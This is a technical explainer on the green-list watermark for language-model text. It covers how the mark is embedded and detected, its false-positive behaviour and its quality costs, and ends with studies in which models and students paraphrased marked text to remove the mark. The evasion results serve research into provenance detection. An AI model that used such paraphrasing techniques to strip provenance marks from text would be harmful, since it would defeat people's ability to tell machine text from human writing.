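# The green-list watermark for language-model text and how well it survives rewriting

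## How the watermark is put into text

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's output that readers do not notice but a program that has the underlying rule can detect. Its purpose is to distinguish machine text from human text. Schools want to know who wrote an essay, social media platforms want to find automated accounts, and AI developers want to keep synthetic text out of their training data. Without a watermark, a program has to infer a text's origin from its style, and nobody has a precise description of how machine style differs from human style. Watermarking avoids this problem by changing how the model writes.

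*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, University of Maryland, 2023) proposed the most widely studied scheme. At every step, the scheme splits the model's vocabulary afresh into a green part and a red part, then makes the model more likely to choose green words. A detector later counts the green words in the text. The scheme doesn't require retraining the model, and running the detector requires the colouring rule but not the model.

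### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a typical vocabulary has 50,000 tokens or more. The model uses the text so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program running the model then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

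A language model has much more freedom to choose the next token at some positions than at others. After "The weather today is" dozens of continuations are plausible, while after "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" there is essentially only one. Entropy measures this freedom, and is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token holds nearly all of it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use their own variant, spike entropy, to predict how many green tokens a passage will contain. Most of the green-list watermark's strengths and weaknesses follow from how it behaves at high and low entropy.

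### The hard rule

The colouring has to look random but be repeatable, because the detector must reconstruct it later. A hash function turns the number that stands for the preceding token into another number with no visible relation to it, and the same input always gives the same output. That output seeds a random number generator, which shuffles the vocabulary. A fixed share γ (gamma) of the shuffled vocabulary becomes the green list for this position, and the rest becomes the red list.

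In the simplest version, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues present as a proof of concept, γ is one half and the model can never produce a red token. A person who does not know the rule picks a red token about half the time. The chance that they write twelve tokens in a row without a red one is 1 in 4,096, so the watermark would be detectable even in a short message.

Banning red-list tokens causes problems where the text allows almost no choice of next token. In many texts, for example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack". If the hash of "Barack" puts "Obama" on the red list, the model cannot write "Barack Obama" anywhere in the document, because the list depends only on the preceding token. With half the vocabulary red at each step, about half of all such fixed pairs would be blocked.

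### The soft rule

The version that people actually use replaces the ban with a bonus:

1. The model computes the logits for the next token as usual.
2. A hash of the preceding token seeds the random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, with share γ, and a red list.
4. The program adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token and leaves the red logits alone.
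5. Softmax turns the adjusted logits into probabilities, and the program samples from them.

For a green token k with logit l(k), the new probability is

e^(l(k) + δ) ÷ [sum of e^(l(i) + δ) over all green tokens i + sum of e^(l(i)) over all red tokens i].

For a red token, the numerator is e^(l(k)) and the denominator is the same. Since e^(l + δ) is e^δ times e^l, the rule multiplies the weight of every green token by e^δ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the green tokens had total probability g before, they have e^δ·g ÷ (1 + (e^δ − 1)·g) afterwards.

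With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the watermark multiplies each green token's weight by e^δ, or about 7.39. Where many continuations are plausible, the green tokens start with roughly half the probability, and their share rises to 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or about 88%. If a single red token such as "Obama" starts with 99% and all the others are green, the green weight grows from 0.01 to 0.074. The red token's probability falls only to 0.99 ÷ 1.064, or about 93%, so it is still the likely choice.

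When one token is nearly certain, it will be green half the time and red half the time. Averaging over the two cases gives an expected green share of about 53% at that position, against 50% with no watermark, so predictable text carries only a weak watermark.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues give examples at these settings. A continuation of an article about the Bee Gees had a z-score of 12.7, meaning that its green count was 12.7 standard deviations above the count expected in unmarked text. An ice hockey item full of dates and times in a fixed format scored only 2.4. A continuation of another sports report scored −1.1. The model had apparently memorised that report, and it reproduced the human-written original with or without the watermark.

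Computer code has the same problem, because syntax dictates much of it. In their follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of text and found that the watermark was weakest in code from GitHub and also weak in legal documents. The bonus can also promote a token that breaks the program. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) therefore restricts the bonus to tokens that the programming language's grammar permits at that point.

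Training a model to follow instructions seems to make its text more predictable too. The follow-up paper compared Llama, an open model, with Vicuna, a chat version of it, and found that Vicuna's watermark was weaker on every kind of text. The researchers doubled δ to 4 for the experiments in which people worked with Vicuna's answers. Since most people use language models as chat assistants, results from plain models probably overstate somewhat how well the method works in practice.

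### How strong to make it

The 2023 experiments used OPT-1.3B, a small open model, and passages of about 200 tokens. The table shows the detection rates at γ = 0.5 alongside the two cases worked out above.

| δ | Green share, if it was 50% before | What a red token keeps, if it held 99% before | Marked passages detected by Kirchenbauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 97% | 76.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 93% | 98.4% |
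| 5 | 99% | 40% | 99.6% |

Raising δ from 1 to 2 improves detection a great deal, but raising it from 2 to 5 adds very little at this length. At 5, the program also usually overrides a word of which the model was 99% sure. Choosing δ is difficult because shorter or more predictable passages would still gain from a larger value, but they are also the ones it damages most.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured the loss of text quality with perplexity, which is high when a larger model assigns low probability to the words of a text. The bonus does no harm at either extreme of entropy. If one token holds all the probability, the bonus cannot change the choice, and if all tokens are equally likely, favoring a random half of them is harmless. Quality suffers at positions in between, where several candidates have substantial but unequal probabilities. The paper also proves that a token's expected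 surprise, on a logarithmic scale, grows by a factor of at most 1 + (e^δ − 1)γ. This bound is not very informative, as it allows a factor of 4.2 at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2.

A smaller γ makes green tokens rarer by chance, so each one is stronger evidence of the watermark. In the 2023 tests, γ = 0.1 gave the best trade-off between watermark strength and perplexity. *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks* (Ajith, Singh and Pruthi, 2023) offers a possible reason why small lists also disturb the model less. Two tokens of the same colour keep their relative odds, and the chance that two given tokens get different colours is 2γ(1 − γ), which is 50% at γ = 0.5 but 18% at γ = 0.1. The follow-up used γ = 0.25 and δ = 2 for most of its experiments.

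The way the program searches for text also affects the watermark. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations going and picks the one with the best overall score. With eight candidates, Kirchenbauer and colleagues got strong watermarks while barely raising perplexity, because the search finds wordings that are both likely and mostly green.

### Hiding the rule

If the hash is public, anyone can check a text for the watermark or see which words to swap to remove it. An operator who wants secrecy can hash the context together with a secret number, called a key. The operator can alternate between several keys for extra protection, but a detector that tries all of them will also find more green tokens in unmarked text.

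An attacker can infer a secret green-list rule from the text it marks. The context width, h, is the number of preceding tokens that determine the green list. With h = 1, the list after "the" is always the same, so an attacker with enough marked text can work out which words follow "the" unusually often. To tabulate every list by brute force, the attacker would have to submit about V^(1 + h) tokens to the detector, where V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion tokens at h = 1, which is conceivable, and 125 trillion at h = 2.

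A wider context therefore hides the rule better but is more brittle. If the five preceding tokens determine each list, changing one token reshuffles the lists at the next five positions. At γ = 0.5, this turns about two and a half green tokens red, not counting the changed token itself, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended an h of only 2 or 3 for the plain rule.

The follow-up uses two schemes. LeftHash is the original one, with h = 1, so only the token immediately to the left determines the colours. SelfHash uses the four preceding tokens (h = 4) and the candidate token itself. It computes a number from each of the four preceding tokens and keeps the smallest, so an edit to one of the four changes the result only about one time in four. For each candidate, it then combines that number with the candidate, draws a green list from the combination, and gives the candidate its bonus only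 if it appears on that list. Doing this for the whole vocabulary would be slow, so the program checks only the 40 candidates with the highest logits.

At γ = 0.25 and δ = 4, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that SelfHash produced text as varied as LeftHash did, measured by how rarely short word sequences repeated, and that its watermark survived paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 better. Its rule is also harder for an outsider to reconstruct. A scheme that simply adds up a wide context of preceding tokens lost much of its robustness under the same paraphrasing, so the improvement depends on how SelfHash uses its four tokens rather than on how many it uses.

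### What the mark costs in quality

The follow-up's measurements suggest that the watermark does little harm to a model's answers. Two chat models answered the first 1,000 questions of TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the right name or phrase. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.523 with no watermark, 0.517 with LeftHash and 0.524 with SelfHash. Zephyr-7B-beta scored 0.616, 0.612 and 0.607, in the same order. With 1,000 questions, these differences are too small to mean much.

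However, the average z-score of the marked answers was between 0.5 and 1.3, far too low for a detector to flag a single answer. The watermark was barely present because short factual answers leave the model little choice. The test shows that the soft rule has little effect in such cases, as intended, but it doesn't show how much a detectable watermark would harm the answers.

A second test used a very strong mark, δ = 4 with γ = 0.25. Graduate students compared pairs of marked and unmarked answers by Vicuna to questions from a Reddit forum, and preferred the unmarked answer in 109 of 177 comparisons, or 62%. If the ratings are treated as independent, this is about three standard deviations from an even split, so readers did notice a difference, though the authors call it a weak majority.

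Ajith and colleagues found larger losses on standard benchmarks. They tested Llama 7B, Mistral 7B and OPT-6.8B, and tuned γ and δ so that a detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch 75% of marked 50-token passages. For the green-list rule, this gave δ between about 1.2 and 2.1, which is not extreme. Across the green-list scheme and two variants of it, models typically lost 10–20% of their advantage over random guessing on classification tasks, about 7% on multiple-choice questions, 10–15% on short answers and 5–15% on translation.

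Classification did badly because the prompt always ends in the same way, for instance with "Answer:", so the same green list applies to every question in the test. If "yes" is green and "no" is red, the model leans towards "yes" on every question. With γ = 0.25 the chance of that split is 0.25 × 0.75, about 19%, and an unlucky split reduced OPT to guessing on a yes/no benchmark. Choosing the green list from more of the preceding tokens would not help if those tokens are also the same in every prompt. The damage depends on the key, so an operator could test a key on one task, find no problem, and still have the model do badly on another.

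Ajith and colleagues also suggest that stronger models lose less performance when watermarked. With the green-list mark, Llama 7B kept an average of 92% of its performance, compared with 94% for Llama 13B and 93% for Llama-2 7B. But the evidence is mixed, because the newer and larger models lost more than Llama 7B on both short-answer benchmarks.

A more recent measurement shows no sign that the problem has gone away. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave three models from 2024 a short paragraph and asked for facts it contained. Each model answered 1,000 questions with and without a watermark. The researchers adjusted the watermark's strength until a detector with a 1% false positive rate caught a chosen share of the watermarked answers. They then subtracted the number of answers the watermark corrected from the number it made wrong. The table gives the net loss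 of accuracy under the green-list rule, in percentage points.

| Model | 50% of marked answers detected | 90% detected | 98% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 2.0 | 14.4 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.3 | 13.7 | 22.7 |

Numbers and dates were affected most. In one example, a patient's lowest blood sugar reading changed from 78 to "around 73", but the rest of the sentence read normally.

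These losses are compatible with the reassuring TriviaQA scores, because the follow-up accepted a weak mark in short factual answers, whereas Ye and colleagues increased the strength until the mark was detectable. Their unmarked answers had a perplexity of 1.45, which means the model had hardly any choice of words. At the 90% detection rate, perplexity had risen to 13. On text this predictable, the plain green-list rule apparently can't provide both accurate answers and a detectable mark. The three models are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may behave differently.

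The loss also depends on the scheme. At the 90% detection rate, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 2.7 points under a watermark in the style of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Anthropic based the watermark for its Claude models on SynthID-Text, according to Simons (2026), in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*. The loss under the green-list rule shrinks if the program withholds the bonus from names, numbers and dates that occur in the source paragraph. Ye and colleagues made this exemption, raised the strength to restore the 90% detection rate, and still cut Llama's loss from 12.9 points to 2.4. Most of the remaining loss arose because the watermark had already changed earlier words in the answer, and the model then attended less to the facts in the source paragraph.

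## How a passage is tested for the watermark

To check a text, the detector needs the hash function, γ, and the key if the operator uses one, but not the language model or the prompt. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that the detector does not need δ either. An operator can therefore use a smaller δ for code than for prose and check both with the same program.

### Counting green tokens

The test has four steps:

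1. Split the text into tokens in the same way as the model does.
2. At each position, hash the preceding token or tokens, with the key, and rebuild the green list.
3. Count the tokens that appear on the green list for their position.
4. Compare this count with the count that unmarked text would give.

The last step is a standard statistical test. It starts from a null hypothesis, which is the assumption that whoever wrote the text did not know the colouring rule. Each token then has a chance γ of being green. A text of T tokens should contain γT green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The z-score is the distance from that average in standard deviations:

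z = (green tokens − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high as the passage did. The detector flags the passage if z exceeds a threshold the operator set beforehand. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly use a threshold of 4, which corresponds to a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 32,000.

The opening example of the 2023 paper is a marked passage of 36 tokens with γ = 0.25. Unmarked text of that length would contain 9 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. The passage contains 28, so z is 19 ÷ 2.6, or about 7.3. The paper gives 7.4 and a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. That p-value apparently comes from the normal distribution, which approximates the count of green tokens poorly this far from the average. An exact calculation gives about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is several hundred times larger but still overwhelming evidence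 that the passage is marked.

Two rates describe how well a detector works at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that it wrongly flags, and the true positive rate is the share of marked texts that it flags. A higher threshold lowers both. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised the threshold from 4 to 5, the true positive rate for 200-token passages at γ = 0.5 fell from 76.7% to 50.4% with δ = 1, but only from 98.4% to 97.8% with δ = 2.

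Researchers often report a single number, the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the follow-up, Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured an AUC above 0.999 for unedited passages of 200 tokens or more, with both LeftHash and SelfHash. The AUC can be misleading when false accusations are harmful enough to require a strict threshold. Suppose nine marked texts in ten score above every human text, and the tenth scores just like human text. The AUC is then 0.95, but a strict threshold will catch only about 90% of the marked texts.

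### How many green tokens to expect

The true positive rate depends on how much freedom the model had, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure with spike entropy. If the model gives token k the probability p(k), the spike entropy at that position is

S = sum over all tokens of p(k) ÷ (1 + m·p(k)).

The settings γ and δ determine the number m, which equals (1 − γ)(e^δ − 1) ÷ (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ). Spike entropy is lowest, at 1 ÷ (1 + m), when one token has all the probability. It is close to 1 when the probability is spread evenly over a large vocabulary.

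The paper proves that if the average spike entropy of a text is at least S, the expected number of green tokens is at least

T × S × γe^δ ÷ (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ).

At γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, m is 0.76 and the last factor is 0.88, which is the green share where many continuations are plausible. If the model has no choice, S is 0.57 and the bound is 0.88 × 0.57 = 0.5, which equals the green share of unmarked text, as it should.

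Kirchenbauer and colleagues checked the theorem on about 500 passages of 200 tokens, generated by OPT-1.3B at these settings. The average spike entropy was 0.807, so the theorem predicts an average of at least 142.2 green tokens. The observed average was 159.5, well above the 128 or so that a passage needs to reach z = 4. The bound is close for small δ but too low for large δ.

The bound implies that the detector should catch at least 98.6% of passages with average spike entropy. It caught 98.4% of all passages, but the close match is a coincidence. If the observed average of 159.5 green-list tokens replaces the bound, the same calculation gives about one miss in two million. Most of the passages the detector actually missed had low entropy, such as the fixed-format hockey item and the memorised sports report. It missed none of the three quarters of passages with the highest spike entropy.

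Spike entropy predicts average scores much better than individual ones. The Bee Gees continuation, which scored 12.7, had a spike entropy of only 0.68. According to the theorem, such a text should have about 120 green tokens, for a z-score of 2.8, but the passage must have had about 190.

### False alarms

A theoretical false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 would be low enough for many uses, but the 2023 experiments were too small to confirm it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested about 500 human texts per setting. They report no false alarms in the text, but at most one per run in a table caption. Even zero false alarms in 500 texts would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below roughly 0.6%, which is about 200 times the theoretical rate. Confirming the theoretical rate would take about 100,000 human texts with no false alarms.

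Repetition in a text should also cause more false alarms than the formula predicts. The formula treats each token's colour as an independent draw, but once the key is chosen, a token always has the same colour after the same preceding token. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name gains a green token with each mention. Suppose every pair of neighbouring tokens in a human text occurs twice. The green count is still right on average, but its standard deviation is √2 times as large as the formula assumes. A threshold of 4 is then actually 2.8 standard deviations, and the false positive rate rises from 0.003% to about 0.2%.

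Repetition can also raise the scores of watermarked text. In one of the 2023 samples, the model continued a restaurant listing by writing "Haley's, 77" over and over. The passage had very low entropy but scored 11.2, probably because the detector counted the same green tokens each time they repeated. Such loops may therefore account for a small part of the high detection rates.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed counting each repeated phrase only once. With h = 1, the detector scores a pair of tokens the first time it occurs, then ignores repeats and leaves them out of T. They expected this to help detect marked text too, since a set phrase containing a red token would otherwise lower the score each time it appeared.

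The follow-up tested this remedy. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the normal distribution implies a threshold of 3.09. Short texts required a threshold close to 4 because the normal approximation is poor for small counts. Longer texts still required more than 3.09 without the correction, but counting repeats once brought the threshold down to about that value.

Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*. They checked 100,000 unmarked Wikipedia texts, each 256 tokens long and in several languages overall, with ten different keys, giving a million tests for every context width. The ordinary z-test produced far more false alarms than the theory predicts. A wider context helped, because longer phrases repeat less often, but the width h would have to be well above 8 for reliable p-values, which would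 make the watermark fragile.

Fernandez and colleagues corrected the test in two ways. They first replaced the normal approximation with the exact binomial distribution, which describes how many heads a biased coin gives in T tosses. This reduced the excess but did not remove it. They then scored each combination of context and token only once, and the measured false positive rates matched the theory at every context width except h = 0, where one green list serves for the whole text. Without this second correction, a Wikipedia entry on an insect genus, which consisted mostly of repeated line breaks, had a p-value of 10⁻²¹, far smaller than that of the marked passage in the 2023 paper's opening example.

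The million tests make a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 credible for text like Wikipedia's. They are weaker evidence for the rates below one in a million that Fernandez and colleagues also claim, because at those rates a million tests should produce at most about one false alarm. Results may differ for other kinds of text, such as forms or legal boilerplate.

Fernandez and colleagues also measured how many watermarked answers the corrected test caught at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. They used Guanaco-7B, a chat version of Llama, with γ = 0.25 and h = 1. The test caught 2% of the answers at δ = 1, 41% at δ = 2, 77% at δ = 3 and 88% at δ = 4. These rates are much lower than the 98.4% in the 2023 paper, although the threshold is only slightly stricter. The answers averaged only about 150 countable tokens, and chat models tend to write more predictable text. For a chatbot's short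 answers, 41% is probably the more realistic figure at δ = 2.

The difference between a theoretical and a real false positive rate matters most when someone checks many texts. A university that tests 100,000 human-written essays should expect about 3 false alarms at a rate of 3 in 100,000, but 100 at a rate of 0.1%. Running the detector again would not clear a wrongly flagged student, because the same text and key always give the same score. A student who often uses phrases that happen to be green under the key might have several essays flagged.

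### Finding a marked passage in a long document

The plain z-test covers the whole document, so human text around a marked passage lowers the z-score. Suppose a report of 1,000 tokens contains a marked passage of 100 tokens, and 65 of those are green at γ = 0.25. On its own, the passage has a z-score of 9.2. If a quarter of the other 900 tokens are green, the report has 290 green tokens against an expected 250. The report's z-score is 2.9, so the detector does not flag it.

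The follow-up introduced a detector called WinMax for such cases. It determines the colour of every token once and keeps a running total of green tokens, so a single subtraction gives the count for any span. It then computes the z-score of every span, of which a 1,000-token document has about 500,000, and reports the highest.

With so many spans, some will score high by chance. At γ = 0.25, six green tokens in a row have a z-score of 4.2. The chance of such a run starting at any given token is 1 in 4,096, but a human text of 1,000 tokens has about a 17% chance of containing one. With the old threshold of 4, WinMax would flag at least one in six human documents of that length. Kirchenbauer and colleagues instead ran WinMax on unmarked text and chose the threshold that gave the false positive rate they wanted. This method is sound, but a very low false positive rate again requires a very large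 collection of human text, preferably of the same length and kind as the documents to be checked.

The higher threshold makes WinMax less useful on short texts, where its scores for human and marked text are closer together than those of the plain test. When the researchers pasted marked passages into human documents, WinMax did clearly better than the plain test only if about a tenth of the document was marked. With larger shares, the two performed about equally. They also tried a detector based on the lengths of unbroken runs of green tokens and found no advantage.

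WinMax can show that a document contains a marked passage, but its highest-scoring span need not begin and end where the passage does. Several papers from 2026 deal with locating marked text, mostly for other watermarks. *Detecting Is Not Counting* (Chen, 2026) studied the Gumbel-max watermark, which uses secret random numbers to pick each token instead of colouring the vocabulary. Chen tested a method that gives a reliable minimum number of marked tokens for a passage chosen in advance. When Chen applied it to whichever passage looked most suspicious, it falsely reported marked tokens in 56% of human documents in a test with OPT and 71% with Qwen. CountScan, a method that corrects for the search, did so in at most 0.2%, and its guaranteed minimum for a passage of 512 tokens was only about 13 tokens lower.

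Another solution is to use separate evidence for finding a passage and for testing it. *FissionGuard* (Wei, Bao and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the evidence from each token to split it into two independent parts. One part selects the passage, and the other tests whether more than a chosen share of it, such as a quarter, is marked. This limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported passages that should not have been. The method assumes that evidence is on a continuous scale, so it would need some adaptation for tokens that are simply green or red.

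Checking every token can also take a lot of computing. *Query-efficient scan-and-search watermark localization* (Wang, Ma and Ma, 2026) describes a detector that first samples tokens from the whole document and then concentrates on the blocks with the strongest evidence and their neighbours. In one test with a watermark other than the green-list one, it found 90% of the marked text after checking 23% of the tokens, while an earlier method had to check about 90% of them. Checking fewer tokens matters less for the green-list rule, where finding a token's colour takes very little computing.

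None of these methods can reliably sort a document token by token. Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (*Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, 2026) prove that, with the Gumbel-max watermark, a text can contain enough evidence to show that some tokens are marked but too little to identify any of them reliably. They also prove that no rule that classifies each token by its own score can find nearly all the marked tokens without also flagging many human ones. The proofs do not cover the green-list watermark, but a single token is weak evidence under that scheme too. At γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, a green token is only about 2.8 times as likely in marked text as in human text, even where the model has many plausible continuations.

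## What the 2023 follow-up found after people and models rewrote the text

People often correct a model's text, paste parts of it into their own documents or have another program reword it, sometimes to hide where it came from. In the 2023 paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated how many changes a watermark made with the hard rule can withstand. Suppose all 1,000 tokens of a text are green, and an attacker who knows the colouring rule changes 200 of them. In the worst case, each change puts in a red token and also turns the next token red, because the next green list depends on the changed token. This leaves 600 green tokens, while unwatermarked text would have about 500, so the z-score is still about 6.3. The attacker would have to change about 220 tokens to bring it below 4.

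Each change does less damage if the attacker doesn't know the rule, since a replacement token is still green half the time. A token is certain to keep its colour only if neither it nor the token before it changes. If the attacker replaces a random share q of the tokens, the expected green share is 0.5 + 0.5(1 − q)². In a 1,000-token text, the attacker has to replace about 64% of the tokens to bring the z-score down to 4.

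These estimates are too optimistic for the soft rule, which produces fewer green tokens to begin with. Rewriting also differs from random replacement, because someone who rephrases every sentence can break up most of the original word pairs. The follow-up therefore tested the soft rule on text that people and other models had rewritten.

### Why length helps

Kirchenbauer and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows that a text is watermarked but does not know the hash, γ or the context width. To be sure of removing the watermark, such an attacker must avoid every sequence of tokens from the original that is long enough to determine a token's colour. This is difficult because a rewrite usually keeps names, technical terms and some phrases. Even a single long word may contain several tokens, which keep their colours if the word is kept. A rewritten text therefore tends to have slightly more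 green tokens than chance would produce, and if the text is long enough, even a small excess is convincing evidence of the watermark.

Let ε be the relative excess, so that a text of T tokens has γT(1 + ε) green ones. Subtracting the expected number, γT, leaves εγT, and the z-score is

z = εγT ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ)) = ε√(γT ÷ (1 − γ)).

Solving for T gives the length at which the expected score reaches a chosen threshold z:

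T = z²(1 − γ) ÷ (ε²γ).

With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of 4, the required length is 48 ÷ ε² tokens. If ε is 0.5, so that 37.5% of the tokens are green, the text must be 192 tokens long. Halving the excess ε to 0.25 quadruples the required length to 768 tokens.

At this length, the expected score equals the threshold, so the detector will catch about half of such texts. To catch 95% of them at ε = 0.25, it would need about 1,600 tokens. The formula also assumes that the excess stays the same throughout the text. It shows that a weak watermark is detectable in principle, but a teacher with a 500-token essay can't get the extra text needed to detect it this reliably.

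### Rewriting by other models

For the machine tests, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had Llama 7B continue news articles, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. They then reworded the output with GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model behind ChatGPT at the time, and with Dipper, an 11-billion-parameter model built for paraphrasing. They tried several instructions for GPT-3.5 and chose one that weakened the watermark more than most.

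Rewriting lowered the AUC from almost 1, but it stayed above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that originally had 600. GPT-3.5 tended to summarise long texts despite instructions to keep their length, and it cut the 600 tokens to about 300 on average. This makes the second result more impressive, since the detector usually had far fewer than 600 tokens. However, most of the evidence about texts longer than 300 tokens comes from the few rewrites that stayed long. Rewritten code was harder to detect than rewritten news, as one would expect from its weaker watermark, while medical text gave results similar to news.

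A detector with an AUC of 0.9 can still miss most of the rewritten texts. Suppose the z-scores of human texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of rewritten texts follow the same distribution shifted up by 1.8, which gives an AUC of 0.9. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate would catch about 30% of the rewritten texts, one with a 0.1% rate would catch 10%, and the usual threshold of 4 would catch little more than 1%. Actual detection rates may be better than in this example, because rewrites vary in how much of the original wording they keep. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used the AUC for their headline results and charted the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate in an appendix.

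Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, had already reported detection rates at a fixed false positive rate. They recommended this measure over the AUC, and thought that even a 1% false positive rate was probably too high in practice. They also built Dipper, a paraphrasing model, and trained it on pairs of passages from different English translations of the same novels. A user can set how many words Dipper changes and how much it reorders the content.

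The table shows the share of 300-token texts that detectors caught at that rate. The first two columns are for the green-list watermark in text from two older models, GPT2-XL and OPT-13B. The last is for DetectGPT, which needs no watermark. It relies on the fact that models tend to give their own text a higher probability than slightly altered versions of it.

| Rewriting by Dipper | Watermark, GPT2-XL | Watermark, OPT-13B | DetectGPT, GPT2-XL |
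|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.9% | 70.3% |
| Light | 97.1% | 96.2% | 28.7% |
| Moderate | 85.8% | 84.8% | 15.4% |
| Heavy | 68.9% | 63.7% | 8.7% |
| Heavy, with content reordered | 57.2% | 52.8% | 4.6% |

About 94% of the most heavily rewritten texts were at least as close in meaning to the original as a typical human paraphrase, according to an automatic similarity measure. The watermark survived much better than the statistical traces that DetectGPT uses, but a single heavy rewrite still made nearly half of the marked texts undetectable. The follow-up used Dipper at a moderate setting, so its results do not contradict these findings.

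### Marked passages inside human documents

In the copy-paste test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues inserted marked passages into human-written text, varying the number of passages and the share of the document they made up. For example, three passages making up a tenth of a 1,000-token document had about 33 tokens each.

The follow-up gives conflicting results for documents in which a quarter of the tokens are marked. In the introduction, Kirchenbauer and colleagues report an AUC above 0.95 when 150 of 600 tokens are marked. In the section on the copy-paste test, they write that with the same share marked, the AUC fell below 0.85 for 600-token documents and below 0.7 for 200-token documents.

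A rough calculation supports the higher figure. Suppose half of the marked tokens are green, a cautious assumption for these settings. A 600-token document with 150 marked tokens has an average z-score of 3.5, and if scores vary only as much as the theory predicts, the AUC is about 0.99. The AUC falls to 0.84 with 60 marked tokens in a document of the same length, and to 0.72 with 20 marked tokens in a 200-token document. These last two values are close to the lower figures in the follow-up, which probably come from the documents the researchers tested with one-tenth of the tokens marked.

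Even if the higher figure is right, an average score of 3.5 means the plain test with a threshold of 4 would miss about two-thirds of the documents.

### Rewriting by people

For the follow-up's human study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues recruited 14 computer science graduate students, both native and non-native speakers of English. Each received a different set of watermarked answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The answers came from Vicuna, a chat version of Llama. The students knew the text was watermarked and had to rewrite it until the watermark was no longer detectable, while keeping the meaning and approximate length.

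The students could use dictionaries, thesauruses and a spell checker, but not AI writing tools. The instructions suggested at most ten minutes per passage, and the session lasted 90 minutes. Everyone got dinner, and the three students whose rewrites had the lowest detection scores each won a $100 gift card. All the students preserved the meaning well, according to an automatic similarity measure.

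The students weakened the watermark more than GPT-3.5 or Dipper did, but their average z-score still reached the detection threshold after about 800 tokens. Two of them left enough of the watermark for detection after about 250 tokens. One student, writer 13, escaped detection because they were good at removing the watermark and submitted too little text for a small excess of green tokens to become visible. Another student completed only part of the work.

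Several features of the study make this result less reassuring than it sounds:

- The watermark was unusually strong, with δ = 4, twice the value in the machine tests.
- They selected 60 passages from answers to 2,758 questions, and kept only answers that had a z-score above 9 before rewriting. For an answer of 300 tokens, this means that at least 47% of the tokens were green, against 25% in unmarked text.
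- They combined the passages by each writer. Vicuna's instructions asked for answers of 200 to 300 words, so 800 tokens correspond to two or three rewritten answers.

By the length formula, an average z-score of 4 after 800 tokens implies an ε of about 0.245, or a green share of 31%. A single answer of 300 tokens with that excess would score only about 2.4, so the detector would miss most individual answers. If the original excess had been half as large and the students had removed the same proportion of it, the detector would have needed about 3,200 tokens to catch them.

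Pooling is reasonable when a platform examines all the posts from one account or a university looks at a student's work over a whole term, but it doesn't help with a single short essay. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also write that detection is certain after 400 to 800 tokens across the human and machine rewrites, but this describes average scores. When the average has just reached the threshold, many individual scores are still below it. The abstract gives a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for the 800-token result, whereas the threshold of 4 in the charts corresponds to about 3 in 100,000.

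### Comparison with other detectors

Krishna and colleagues proposed another defence against paraphrasing, called retrieval. The company that runs the model stores everything the model generates. To check a text, the company searches this database for an output with similar content and flags the text if the match is close enough. A paraphrase keeps the content, so this method should work even if almost every word has changed.

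In tests on answers to questions, retrieval detected 97.8% of GPT2-XL's most heavily rewritten texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55.8% for the watermark. With 15 million stored outputs, it still detected 97.3% of paraphrases in a collection based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia figure was 90% with one million outputs, so detection gets worse as the database grows, and a popular chatbot could exceed 15 million outputs within days. Retrieval also needs about 50 tokens to work well, creates a privacy risk by storing users' text, and cannot detect text from models that people run on their own computers.

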